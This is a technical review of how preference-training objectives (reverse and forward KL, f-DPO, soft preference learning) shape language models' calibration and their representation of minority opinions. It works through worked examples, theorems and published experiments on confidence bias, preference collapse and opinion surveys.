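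In the 60–40 example, reverse KL at β = 0.1 moves the policy a distance of 0.45. The theorem's upper limit on the rise in ECE is then 1.9, and the actual rise is 0.39. For Jensen-Shannon the limit is 4√(2 · D), where D is the textbook divergence. This is uninformative once D reaches 1/32, because the limit is then 1 and ECE cannot exceed 1. For multiple-choice questions, one can apply the theorem to the option letters alone, where the divergence may be much smaller than over whole answers. Even there, an upper limit cannot show that one divergence is better than another, because a policy may move far without losing calibration.

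The proof also has a gap, because it treats ECE as equal to the error measured on each question separately. ECE groups answers given with the same confidence and compares that confidence with the group's accuracy, so overconfidence on one question can offset underconfidence on another. Without this offsetting, the error can be much larger.

A small example shows that the theorem can fail for ECE as the paper defines it. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 65% on every question, and A is right on 65% of them, so the ECE is zero. Now change the probability to 65.01% where A is right and 64.99% where it is wrong. The KL is about 0.00000002, so the theorem limits the rise in ECE to about 0.0004. But answers given with 65.01% confidence are now always right and those given with 64.99% are always wrong, so the exact ECE jumps to about 0.45. Experiments usually avoid such jumps by grouping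 similar confidences into bins. The proof does establish a bound on the average error per question, which is a different quantity.

### What the f-DPO calibration experiment measured

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on the Pythia models they had trained on HH data with each divergence at three values of β. They report that ECE rose during training and that a larger β limited the rise. They do not compare the divergences numerically or say that any of them gave better calibration than the rest.

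The experiment measured the models' confidence about which replies people prefer. It converted each model's scores for two replies to a prompt into probabilities, and counted the prediction as correct if the person had chosen the reply with the higher probability. It included no factual questions, so a model could do well and still be overconfident about chemistry or history.

A model that has learned little can also have a low ECE on this task, since guessing at 50–50 odds gives a perfect score. At β = 0.1, the forward KL model ranked only 54% of held-out pairs correctly in the main experiment, so a low ECE would be weak evidence in its favor.

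The effect of β is the more useful finding, and it agrees with the calculation above. Slocum and colleagues also measured ECE for their entropy-weighting method.

### Reward models that favor confident wording

The reward model scores a response's expressions of confidence along with the rest of its text. If confident wording earns more reward, training will make the model sound more confident, whichever divergence is used. Under reverse KL at β = 0.1, a reward bonus of only 0.2 multiplies the odds of the confident wording by 7.4.

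Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor answers that state high confidence. They made two copies of each answer from RewardBench, a dataset for testing reward models, and added a random confidence score to each copy, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy more reward, even for answers that people had rejected. A DPO model's implied rewards had the same bias.

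When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions, supervised models gave a range of scores, while the PPO and DPO versions gave mostly high ones.

Higher stated confidence did not always mean higher ECE. The paper says that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but for Llama3-8B, PPO had a lower ECE than the supervised model in 9 of 12 comparisons across six datasets and two prompt styles. For Mistral-7B with direct answers, ECE rose on five of the six datasets, mostly by a small amount.

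Accuracy explains much of this. On GSM8K, with reasoning, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% after PPO, and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Both ECE values are close to the share of wrong answers, as one would expect if the model states nearly full confidence every time. PPO did not teach the model to recognise when it was wrong.

Leng and colleagues tested three remedies:

- **PPO-M** retrains the reward model on answers with confidence scores attached, so that high confidence earns more on preferred answers and less on rejected ones.
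- **PPO-C** leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score, calculates the reward for the bare answer, and compares this with a running average. High confidence then adds to an above-average reward and subtracts from a below-average one.
- **CDPO** adds the comparisons used in PPO-M to the DPO loss.

For Llama3-8B with direct answers on CommonsenseQA, ECE was 0.173 with PPO, 0.121 with PPO-M and 0.046 with PPO-C, and accuracy hardly changed. On TruthfulQA, ECE was 0.425, 0.399 and 0.349, respectively. CDPO reduced Mistral-7B's ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.291 to 0.104, but its ECE on SciQ rose slightly, from 0.085 to 0.097. Scores on general chat benchmarks stayed about the same or improved.

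These methods still give a model no incentive to state its actual probability of being right. In PPO-C, the adjustment to the reward is linear in the confidence score, so the best score to state is 10 when the expected reward is above average and 0 otherwise. The method also relies on the reward model to distinguish good answers from bad, so a false answer that gets a high reward still earns a bonus for confidence.

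### Rewards for correctness alone

A checker that marks answers right or wrong has no bias towards confident wording, but it can still make a model overconfident. A wrong answer gets zero reward whether the model gave it a probability of 55% or 99%. As in the 60–40 example, a model that always chooses A receives more reward on average than one that chooses it 60% of the time.

When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, its average token-based confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. They also measured positive calibration error (PCE), which covers only groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The last three methods are attempts to improve calibration.

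| Training | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | Token | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| GRPO | Token | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 |
| Before GRPO | Verbal | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| GRPO | Verbal | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| CCGSPG | Token | 57.6% | 0.230 | 0.283 |
| RLCR | Verbal | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| DCPO | Verbal | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.126 |

GRPO lowered ECE for both token probabilities and verbal confidence because accuracy rose. PCE rose for token probabilities, which the paper takes as evidence that training made overconfidence worse, but fell for verbal confidence. The PCE figures need some caution because, by the paper's formula, PCE is only part of the sum that makes up ECE and can't be larger than it, yet in several rows it is. The published numbers probably average over only the overconfident answers. If so, they measure how overconfident those answers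 are, not how common they are.

The loss is clearer in their AUROC results. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. After GRPO, it fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532, barely better than chance, for verbal confidence. Lowering every stated confidence by the same rule cannot fix this because the order of the answers stays the same.

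RLCR adds to the reward a penalty based on the Brier score of the stated confidence. It greatly improved calibration but lost some accuracy. On the 2024 AIME competition, for example, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for GRPO with verbal confidence. CCGSPG, which changes the GRPO objective according to token-based confidence, also lost accuracy. Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. When a model is overconfident and its confidence tends to be higher on right answers, an update that raises accuracy also raises confidence, while an update that improves calibration lowers both.

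The same paper proposes DCPO, which rewards correctness and calibration separately. The model first writes its reasoning and answer, then a confidence score. The correctness reward applies only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward applies only to the tokens of the score. Removing this separation lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 57.3% and doubled expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.258.

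DCPO's calibration reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. If the target were 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward would encourage extreme scores. A model that is right 70% of the time would lose 0.42 on average by stating 70%, but only 0.30 by stating 100%. DCPO therefore uses a target that combines each answer's own result with the share of correct answers among all samples for the same question. If the target were that share alone, 70% would be the best score to state.

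### Repairing calibration after preference training

A developer can also correct the model after preference training instead of changing the training itself. *Know When You're Wrong* applied supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning and restored a Qwen3 model's calibration on seven benchmarks. For open-ended questions, it had the model judge its own answer as right or wrong and used the probability of that judgment as the confidence. Because the judgment is a choice between two tokens, this method needs no repeated sampling and avoids the problem that the same answer can be worded in many ways.

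Kadavath and colleagues had tried a similar method of self-judgment on pretrained models and found it poorly calibrated, though adding examples to the prompt improved it. Showing a model several of its own alternative answers also helped it tell right answers from wrong ones, much as asking for four guesses later helped the chat models.

Xiao and colleagues attribute overconfidence after DPO to preference collapse, the tendency of a tuned model to give nearly all its probability to preferred answers. They argue that this tendency carries over to factual multiple-choice questions, where the model puts too much probability on one option. Fine-tuning on knowledge from the relevant subject reduced the overconfidence.

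They also ask how much calibration can be improved without making the model less accurate, and use bounds on ECE to define two regimes. In the calibratable regime, their calibration-aware fine-tuning can correct the model's confidence without lowering performance. Further fine-tuning for accuracy eventually moves a model into the non-calibratable regime, where this no longer works. For models in that regime, they add an ECE penalty to the training loss and use an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating unknown quantities and refitting the model. The penalty keeps calibration error low while accuracy training continues.

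These repairs are meant to improve factual calibration, but they could make a model worse at representing opinion, where there may be no correct option to train towards.

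## What happens to minority preferences and views?

A question of opinion may have no correct answer, so a model's confidence can't always be compared with its accuracy. Distributional calibration instead requires a model to express each view about as often as people hold it. Preference training can fail to achieve this because a small β magnifies the majority's lead and because the penalty preserves the reference model's leanings. Some information about minorities is lost earlier, when the reward model reduces many people's judgments to one score, and no choice of divergence can recover it.

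### How a fifth of the labelers disappears

Slocum and colleagues state the effect of β as a short theorem. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a share p of labelers prefers y. Under reverse KL, and equally under DPO, the best policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β).

This is the reverse KL target with the Bradley-Terry reward written in terms of p. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, an 80–20 split among labelers at β = 0.1 becomes the 99.9999–0.0001 split calculated earlier. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the labelers' shares to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.01, even a 51–49 split becomes 98–2.

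They extend the result to more than two answers, with p as the share of people whose favorite answer is y. (This requires the Plackett-Luce model, which generalizes Bradley-Terry to choices among several options.) One of their examples asks for the best way to reduce income inequality and imagines how opinion might divide. The table applies the target formulas to those shares, assuming a reference model that gives each answer 25% of the time:

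| Answer | Population | Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | Forward KL, β = 0.1 | Forward KL, β = 1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 55% | 99.996% | 94.3% | 55.0% |
| Expand education and training | 20% | 0.004% | 2.4% | 17.8% |
| Universal basic income | 15% | 0.0002% | 1.9% | 15.0% |
| Lower taxes on the wealthy | 10% | 0.000004% | 1.4% | 12.2% |

At β = 0.1, forward KL still gives the three minority views noticeable probability, although their combined share falls from 45% to under 6%. It also shrinks the relative differences between them, so education has twice the support of tax cuts but only 1.7 times the probability. Raising β until the leading answer has the right share still leaves two of the other shares about two percentage points off. Of the five regularizers compared earlier, only reverse KL can reproduce all four shares, which it does at β = 1.

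Throughout, p is the share of labelers who prefer an answer, which may differ from the share of the public who hold the view it expresses. Someone who opposes a higher minimum wage may still prefer an answer that explains both sides. The theorem applies to public opinion only to the extent that labelers reward answers they agree with.

### The reference model's leanings

Setting β to 1 removes the exponent, but it makes the policy proportional only if the reference model is neutral. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that a bias remains even when the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. At β = 1, for any two answers,

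policy's odds = reference model's odds × population's odds.

If 80% of people prefer A but the reference model produces A only 20% of the time, the two cancel and the policy splits 50–50. If the reference model already matches the population at 80–20, the policy ends up at 94–6 because training counts the same preference twice.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. If the reference model almost never gives an answer, the trained policy will almost never give it either, whatever people prefer. For example, if the reference model gives an answer 1% of the time and 80% of people prefer it, the trained policy gives it only 3.9% of the time.

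Lowering β weakens the reference model's influence but strengthens the majority's. In the last example, a β of about 0.23 would bring the neglected answer up to 80%. On another question with the same 80–20 split but a neutral reference model, the tuned model would give the majority's answer 99.7% of the time at that β, so no single β can match the split on both questions.

The term "preference collapse" has also acquired a second meaning. Raheja and Pochhi use it for a problem that a KL penalty remedies: without the penalty, the policy gives only the answer with the highest reward. Xiao and colleagues prove that result too, but they use the term for a different failure, which the penalty helps cause.

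### Does another divergence remove the reference model's influence?

Xiao and colleagues say that replacing KL with any other f-divergence leaves the bias in place. Their argument uses a formula for the best policy that omits λ, the multiplier that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Without λ, the formula can give the wrong probabilities. In an example with a neutral reference model and β = 1, an 80–20 preference for A over B makes A's reward 1.39 higher. Under forward KL, the formula gives A a probability of 71% if the rewards are −1 and −2.39, but 29% if they are 2.39 and 1. Bradley-Terry treats these two cases as identical, and the correct probability is 76% in both.

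With λ restored, as in the general solution from Wu and colleagues, the odds between two answers are

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · g((r(A) − λ)/β) / g((r(B) − λ)/β),

where g is the inverse of f′. The reference model's odds are still there as a factor, so Xiao and colleagues are right that changing f does not remove them. But λ also depends on the reference model, which allows the second factor to offset the first. Under reverse KL, λ cancels and no offset is possible. Under forward KL, the offset can be large, but only for an answer with a high reward.

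The next table shows this for an 80–20 split at β = 1. The first column shows how often the reference model gives the answer, and the other columns show how often the best policy does.

| Share under reference model | Popular answer, reverse KL | Popular answer, forward KL | Unpopular answer, reverse KL | Unpopular answer, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 76% | 20% | 24% |
| 10% | 31% | 44% | 2.7% | 4.3% |
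| 1% | 3.9% | 30% | 0.25% | 0.42% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 28% | 0.0025% | 0.0042% |

Under forward KL, the popular answer recovers to at least 28% however rare it was in the reference model, because its reward lead of 1.39 is larger than β. At β = 0.1 it would recover to about 93%. The unpopular answer does not recover under either penalty, and its share falls in proportion to its share in the reference model. A smaller β widens the gap between the two penalties. At β = 0.1, reverse KL cuts a rare, unpopular answer to about a millionth of its reference share, while forward KL cuts it to about a fifteenth.

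Changing the divergence can prevent preference collapse for majority views that the reference model neglects, but not for neglected minority views, which are the most at risk.

### Probability ratios between long answers

To show that preference collapse happens in practice, Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt in a dataset, using Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They calculated how the reference model divided its probability between the two. The split was usually close to 100–0, but the reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more even.

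Long texts produce such splits whatever opinions they express. If a model gives each token a probability of 50% on average, a 100-token answer is about a thousand times as probable as a 110-token answer, so it gets 99.9% of their combined probability even if both make the same point. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is the explanation. Comparing answers of equal length would not solve the problem, because small differences per token also compound. If each token in one 100-token answer is 10% more probable than its counterpart in another, the first answer is about 14,000 times as probable as the second.

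A view's representation depends on the total probability of all its wordings, which may be high even though each wording is rare. Researchers can estimate this total by classifying many sampled answers, or avoid the problem by asking the model to answer with a single letter. The formula for preference collapse is still correct, but these measurements don't show how unbalanced reference models are between opinions.

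### One reward for people who disagree

Before any divergence penalty applies, the reward model has combined the preferences of people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the reward model's input omits something that affects the labels, such as who the labeler is, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by the share of people who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair and a reward model that can assign any scores.

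Under Borda count, the majority's favorite can lose. Suppose 60 labelers rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60–40, so its average win rate is 60%. B loses to A 40–60 but beats C unanimously, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore puts B first, although most labelers prefer A. Without C in the data, A would come first. How a minority fares can thus depend on which other answers the labelers compared.

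Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and sometimes mentions the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather read about something else, while the others may need the grant to afford college. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it then raises the average benefit by 3.2 units, but the labels show only an 80–20 preference against it. With reverse KL at β = 0.1 and a neutral reference model, the chatbot would mention the grant about once in a million answers.

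No regularizer can fix this, because the training objective contains only the fitted reward and the reference model. If low-income students gained 0.1 units instead of 20, the labels would stay the same, and so would the optimal policy under every divergence. Forward KL would keep more answers about the grant, but it would have the same effect on any other answer with the same reward and reference probability, regardless of how much anyone needed it.

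Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. The problem disappears in some cases, such as when disagreement acts like the same random noise on every answer. They also warn that giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous, and that labelers may gain influence under Borda count by misreporting their preferences. Better data would help, because identifying different types of labeler requires rankings of at least three answers, according to a result cited by Raheja and Pochhi.

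A reward model can at least detect disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on Anthropic's HH data, in which some labelers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the team combined the two datasets without marking which was which.

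A reward model can score each answer by the low end of its range of estimated scores. In one version of this method, the model scored a harmful answer above a safe one 13% of the time on prompts designed to elicit harm, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. The method would also penalize any answer that people disagree about, so it is better suited to safety than to representing minorities.

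### Opinion surveys before and after tuning

Survey questions test these ideas more directly, because researchers know how people answered them. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how closely its answer probabilities matched the public's answers. They based the scores on Wasserstein distance, which treats a mismatch between neighboring options on an ordered scale as a smaller error than one between options far apart.

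OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model trained with RLHF, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its answers matched the public's less well than those of the base model davinci, and similarity fell more for very conservative respondents (from 0.772 to 0.661) than for liberals (from 0.774 to 0.721). On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates. For example, it expressed 99% approval of Joe Biden. Prompting models to answer as a member of a particular group usually improved the match but did not remove the disparities between groups.

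The p^(1/β) formula predicts this concentration, but the study cannot attribute it to the KL penalty because the companies had published incomplete descriptions of their models, and a tuned model from AI21 Labs behaved much like the base models. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the question beyond the United States with a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA.

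*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined that dataset with 19 others on opinions, moral choices and other behavior, and compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree, by up to 40 points on a scale where 0 is a uniform guess and 100 is a perfect match, but made them worse on the questions that divided people most. Across groups of questions sorted by how divided people were, the correlation between disagreement and the benefit of tuning was −0.94.

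Hu and colleagues attribute this to the mode-seeking KL divergence in RLHF, but they did not vary the divergence, and their way of measuring doesn't fit the explanation well. They read the base models' answers from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages. A tuned model could put all its probability on one reply, and that reply could still give accurate percentages, such as 30% for A and 70% for B. Part of the pattern may also be mechanical, because a model whose predictions are close to uniform will do well when people split evenly and badly when they agree, even if it has learned nothing about their opinions.

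*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo et al., 2026) separated the two kinds of measurement, using 59 Pew questions about economics and three pairs of base and tuned models. In one test, each model repeatedly played an individual survey participant and answered in its own words, and another language model matched the answers to the survey options. In the other, the model directly estimated the percentage of the public that chose each option. The table gives the total variation distance from the real answers, averaged over the general public and six groups such as Republicans and Protestants. Lower is better, and a uniform guess scores 0.271.

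| Model family | Sampled answers, base | Sampled answers, tuned | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Even with their temperature raised to 1.5, tuned models did much worse than base models when sampled. Two of the three did better at stating percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on stated percentages, scored 0.142. Tuning evidently leaves much of a model's knowledge of public opinion intact but makes its sampled answers less representative.

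However, the base models are a weak baseline, since by this measure their sampled answers were about as far from the public's as a uniform guess. They did clearly better than a uniform guess on Wasserstein distance, so their errors tended to fall on neighboring options.

Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while tuned models roughly doubled them. When a tuned model answers as Republicans or Democrats, it therefore tends to exaggerate how far apart they are.

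Grief-Albert and colleagues leave open which stage of training is responsible. The regularizer may not be the main cause in the Olmo models, because Karouzos and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning removed much of the 7B family's diversity before any KL penalty applied. The survey also dates from 2019, years before the models' training data ends, so some of the error may reflect real changes in opinion.

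Adjusting the temperature gives a rough idea of how much of the mismatch is simple overconcentration. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested a one-billion-parameter Llama chat model on the Pew questions. Its average Wasserstein distance from the public's answers was 0.22. Choosing the best single temperature reduced this to 0.17, and training directly on the survey percentages reduced it to 0.13 on unseen questions, so temperature alone achieved a little over half of the improvement. However, when Jo used the same direct training on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, the model lost its ability to write creatively.

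### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment that trained models with different divergences and compared their opinions with a population's. Wang and colleagues cited narrow political views as a reason to replace reverse KL, but tested their models on film reviews and assistant replies.

Slocum and colleagues came closest to measuring what happens to minority views, in an appendix on political opinions. They sampled 32 open-ended responses from each model to each of the 60 statements in the Political Compass test, and had GPT-4o mini score each response from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). They measured diversity as the standard deviation of the scores for each statement. Responses from ordinary DPO varied least. Responses from DPO sampled at a temperature of 1.4 and from a model trained with their entropy-weighting method both varied more, by similar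 amounts on the median statement.

The test varied the temperature and the entropy weight but not the f-divergence. It also had no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether the extra variety made the models more representative. Some of the variety may have been noise. In one printed example, a response at temperature 1.4 breaks down into fragments of code and several languages, but the judge still scores it as strong agreement.

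Testing the team's seven f-DPO models on the same statements would have been an easy first step, and using survey questions would have been even better.

*APPA* (2026) uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to reward a model for matching the opinion shares of different groups. The divergence defines the training goal rather than measuring the model's distance from a reference model.

A proper test would need to measure the opinions of both the reference model and the trained policy, because the theory predicts that the policy's opinions depend on the reference model's. It would also need preference data in which labelers disagree about the opinions themselves. If they disagree only about tone or length, p^(1/β) can't be used to predict what will happen to political views.

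### Should answers be proportional?

Researchers disagree about how a model should answer when people hold different views. Jo distinguishes distributional pluralism, in which the model gives each answer as often as people in the population would, from Overton pluralism, in which a single answer presents the range of reasonable views. A third goal is steerability, the ability to answer from a particular perspective on request.

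Proportional answers make sense when a model stands in for a population, as in a simulated survey or a trial run of a questionnaire. A model that leaves out the 20% gives the wrong result in these cases. If the researcher needs only the percentages, asking a tuned model to estimate them may work better than sampling.

Proportionality is harder to defend in ordinary conversation. Each user sees one answer, so with an 80–20 split, one user in five would get the minority's view and the other four would not learn that it exists. Proportionality also requires choosing a population to match, and Santurkar and colleagues note that matching some groups can be undesirable, for instance when their views are racist. On matters of fact, proportional answers would repeat common misconceptions.

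For a single user with a contested question, an answer that presents several views is usually more informative than one that presents only one. A model that always gave such an answer would have almost no diversity across samples, so entropy and survey-matching scores would both underrate it. If labelers prefer balanced answers, a small β could even help by making those answers more frequent.

The difficulty is deciding which views to include. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that datasets for this purpose record who proposed and who validated each viewpoint, along with any disagreement about which views are relevant or defensible. Measurement is improving. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two recent benchmarks, OvertonBench and PluralEval, that measure how many of people's viewpoints appear in a model's answers.

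The case for favoring the majority is that some disagreement is only error. Slocum and colleagues suggest that much of the 37% disagreement between raters in the HH data is random. Overweighting the majority then works like taking a vote among unreliable judges. This may be one reason why their models' quality dropped as they raised the entropy weight towards the level that would give proportional answers. (Xiao and colleagues attribute the 37% to the OpenAI project instead, but the disagreement rate there was about 27%.)

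Suppose every pair in such a dataset has one better answer and each rater independently picks it with the same probability. If that probability is about 75.5%, two raters will disagree 37% of the time. With a neutral reference model, reverse KL at β = 0.1 then gives the better answer more than 99.99% of the time, which improves on the raters. But the labels would look the same if nobody had made a mistake and 24.5% of people sincerely preferred the other answer. In that case, the same policy would almost never give the answer those people prefer.

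Majority weighting is therefore appropriate for mistakes about facts, arithmetic or instructions, but not for differences in values. Researchers cannot distinguish the two from pooled comparisons, but they could by asking the same raters again. Raters who contradict their own earlier choices are probably guessing, while a group that repeatedly makes the same minority choice is expressing a preference.

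## Can changing the objective do what changing the divergence does not?

An unpopular answer that the reference model rarely gives stays rare under all five regularizers compared earlier. A different divergence also cannot make two equally good answers equally likely when the reference model favors one of them. Several research groups have therefore kept the KL divergence, or part of it, and changed the weight on entropy, the reward, or the choice of preference pairs instead. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, says that weakening or replacing the KL penalty can widen the range of solutions a model finds but often destabilizes training or lowers first-attempt accuracy.

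### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

The reverse KL penalty rewards entropy and also discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference model. Ordinary RLHF gives both effects the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the entropy-weighting method of Slocum and colleagues, gives them separate weights and maximises

average of r(y) + α · entropy − β · cross-entropy,

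where the cross-entropy is the average of −log π_ref(y) over the policy's answers. (This α is unrelated to the alpha divergences.) Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. The best policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α).

With two answers, one of which a share p of labelers prefers, this becomes π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α). GX-Chen and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for a KL penalty with an added entropy bonus. SPL also has a version that trains directly on preference pairs, as DPO does:

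loss = −log σ( α·log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − β·log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) ).

If the reference model is neutral between answers, SPL has the same optimal policy as reverse KL with β increased to equal α. The two differ only when the reference model favors some answers over others. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, the SPL policy's odds are people's preference odds multiplied by the reference model's odds to the power 0.1, which reduces the reference model's influence. The table compares this with reverse KL at β = 1 when 80% of people prefer one of two answers.

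| Share under reference model | Popular answer, reverse KL | Popular answer, SPL | Unpopular answer, reverse KL | Unpopular answer, SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 31% | 76% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 72% | 0.25% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 61% | 0.0025% | 9% |

When the reference model gives the unpopular answer 1%, forward KL at β = 1 gives it only 0.42%, while SPL gives it 14%, close to the 20% of people who prefer it. In theory, changing the objective can protect a minority view that the reference model neglects, which changing the divergence cannot do.

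### A temperature on whole answers

SPL's target distribution is the DPO target distribution raised to the power β/α and rescaled to sum to 1. The ratio α/β therefore acts as a sampling temperature applied to whole answers instead of individual tokens.

Suppose a model has a best answer with a probability of 54%, a second-best with 40%, and 100 broken answers that share the remaining 6%. The best answer and the broken ones begin with the same token and differ in the second. The second-best answer begins with another token, and nothing else can follow it. Here is the effect of a temperature of 2:

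| Answer | Original | Token by token | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 54% | 13% | 19% |
| Second-best | 40% | 45% | 17% |
| All broken answers | 6% | 42% | 64% |

Token-by-token temperature scaling makes the second-best answer the most likely, while scaling whole answers preserves their original order. Slocum and colleagues present this as an important advantage of SPL. But preserving the order does not prevent nonsense. In this example, broken answers gain even more probability under whole-answer scaling than under token-by-token scaling.

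The trained SPL models did better than the example suggests. Even at α/β = 11, their output was not mostly nonsense, whereas DPO models became incoherent at token temperatures above about 1.5. One likely reason is that SPL training starts from a fluent model and uses fixed pairs of mostly readable replies, so the loss never directly raises the probability of broken text. If so, the models stay fluent partly because training stops short of the objective's exact optimum.

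### What SPL achieved on Mistral-7B

In the chat experiments, Slocum and colleagues used the same starting model, data and β as in their f-DPO comparison, and tried eight ratios of α to β, from 1 to 11. They plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality: win rate on a chat benchmark, score from a separate reward model, and likelihood under the reference model. SPL beat DPO with ordinary temperature scaling on all nine plots. On six, it also beat DPO with sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens. When asked for short stories about a doctor, the DPO model often reused the same name and family relationship. The SPL model with a ratio of 2 varied them, and produced far fewer non-words than DPO at a temperature of 1.4.

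The mathematics tests used a different Mistral-7B model, trained on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. The table shows how often at least one attempt at a GSM8K problem succeeded. Hard problems are those that took Mistral-Instruct more than 64 attempts to solve.

| Problems and attempts | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 1 attempt | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
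| Hard, 64 attempts | 38.0% | 41.1% | 42.4% | 32.9% |
| Hard, 128 attempts | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| Medium, 128 attempts | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| Easy, 1 attempt | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.9% |

SPL beat DPO by about 10 percentage points on the hard problems with 128 attempts, but lost by about the same margin on easy problems with one attempt. Part of the gain came from less repetition, since 30–40% of the solutions in a set of 128 were duplicates. Variety also helps most where success is rare. If the chance of solving a problem rises from 1% to 1.5% per attempt, the chance of solving it within 128 attempts rises from 72% to 86%. A fall from 20% to 15% per attempt on an easier problem makes almost no difference over 128 attempts.

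The gain on hard problems is not robust. It was measured on only part of a sample of 200 problems, and at a ratio of 1.2 SPL did worse than DPO on those hard problems. When both methods used min-p sampling, which drops tokens much less likely than the most likely one, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on hard problems from MATH, a more difficult dataset.

The ratios that helped in mathematics are also far too low to protect minority views. At β = 0.1 and a ratio of 1.1, the target turns an 80–20 preference into odds of about 300,000 to 1 in favor of the majority's answer. The minority's answer gets 0.1% of the probability at a ratio of 2 and 3% at a ratio of 4. It reaches its proportional 20% only at a ratio of 10. Slocum and colleagues found the best balance of quality and diversity at a ratio well below 10.

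They also tested calibration on MMLU and TruthfulQA, using the probabilities of the answer letters. DPO made calibration worse than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. As the ratio increased, calibration error soon fell below the supervised model's level, while accuracy stayed about the same. Ratios slightly above 1 gave better accuracy and better calibration than DPO.

The theory predicts that SPL can improve calibration. In the earlier example where the right answer is A on 60% of questions, SPL's odds in favor of A are 1.5^((1 + β)/α). At β = 0.1, these equal the calibrated odds of 1.5 when α = 1.1, so α/β is 11. But for single-letter answers, a developer can also repair calibration by adjusting the temperature after training. The experiment compared SPL with DPO and the supervised model but not with a temperature-adjusted DPO model, so it does not show that retraining was necessary.

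### Matching the reward model's preferences

Xiao and colleagues asked which regularizer would make the policy reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly, so that π(y) ∝ e^(r(y)). Let R(π) be a bonus that depends on the probability the policy gives an answer. The policy then maximises Σ π(y) · (r(y) + R(π(y))), and at the optimum every answer satisfies

r(y) + R(π) + π · R′(π) = constant.

For the policy to match the preferences, r(y) must equal log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this gives

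R(π) + π · R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π · R(π). Integrating and dividing by π leaves

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

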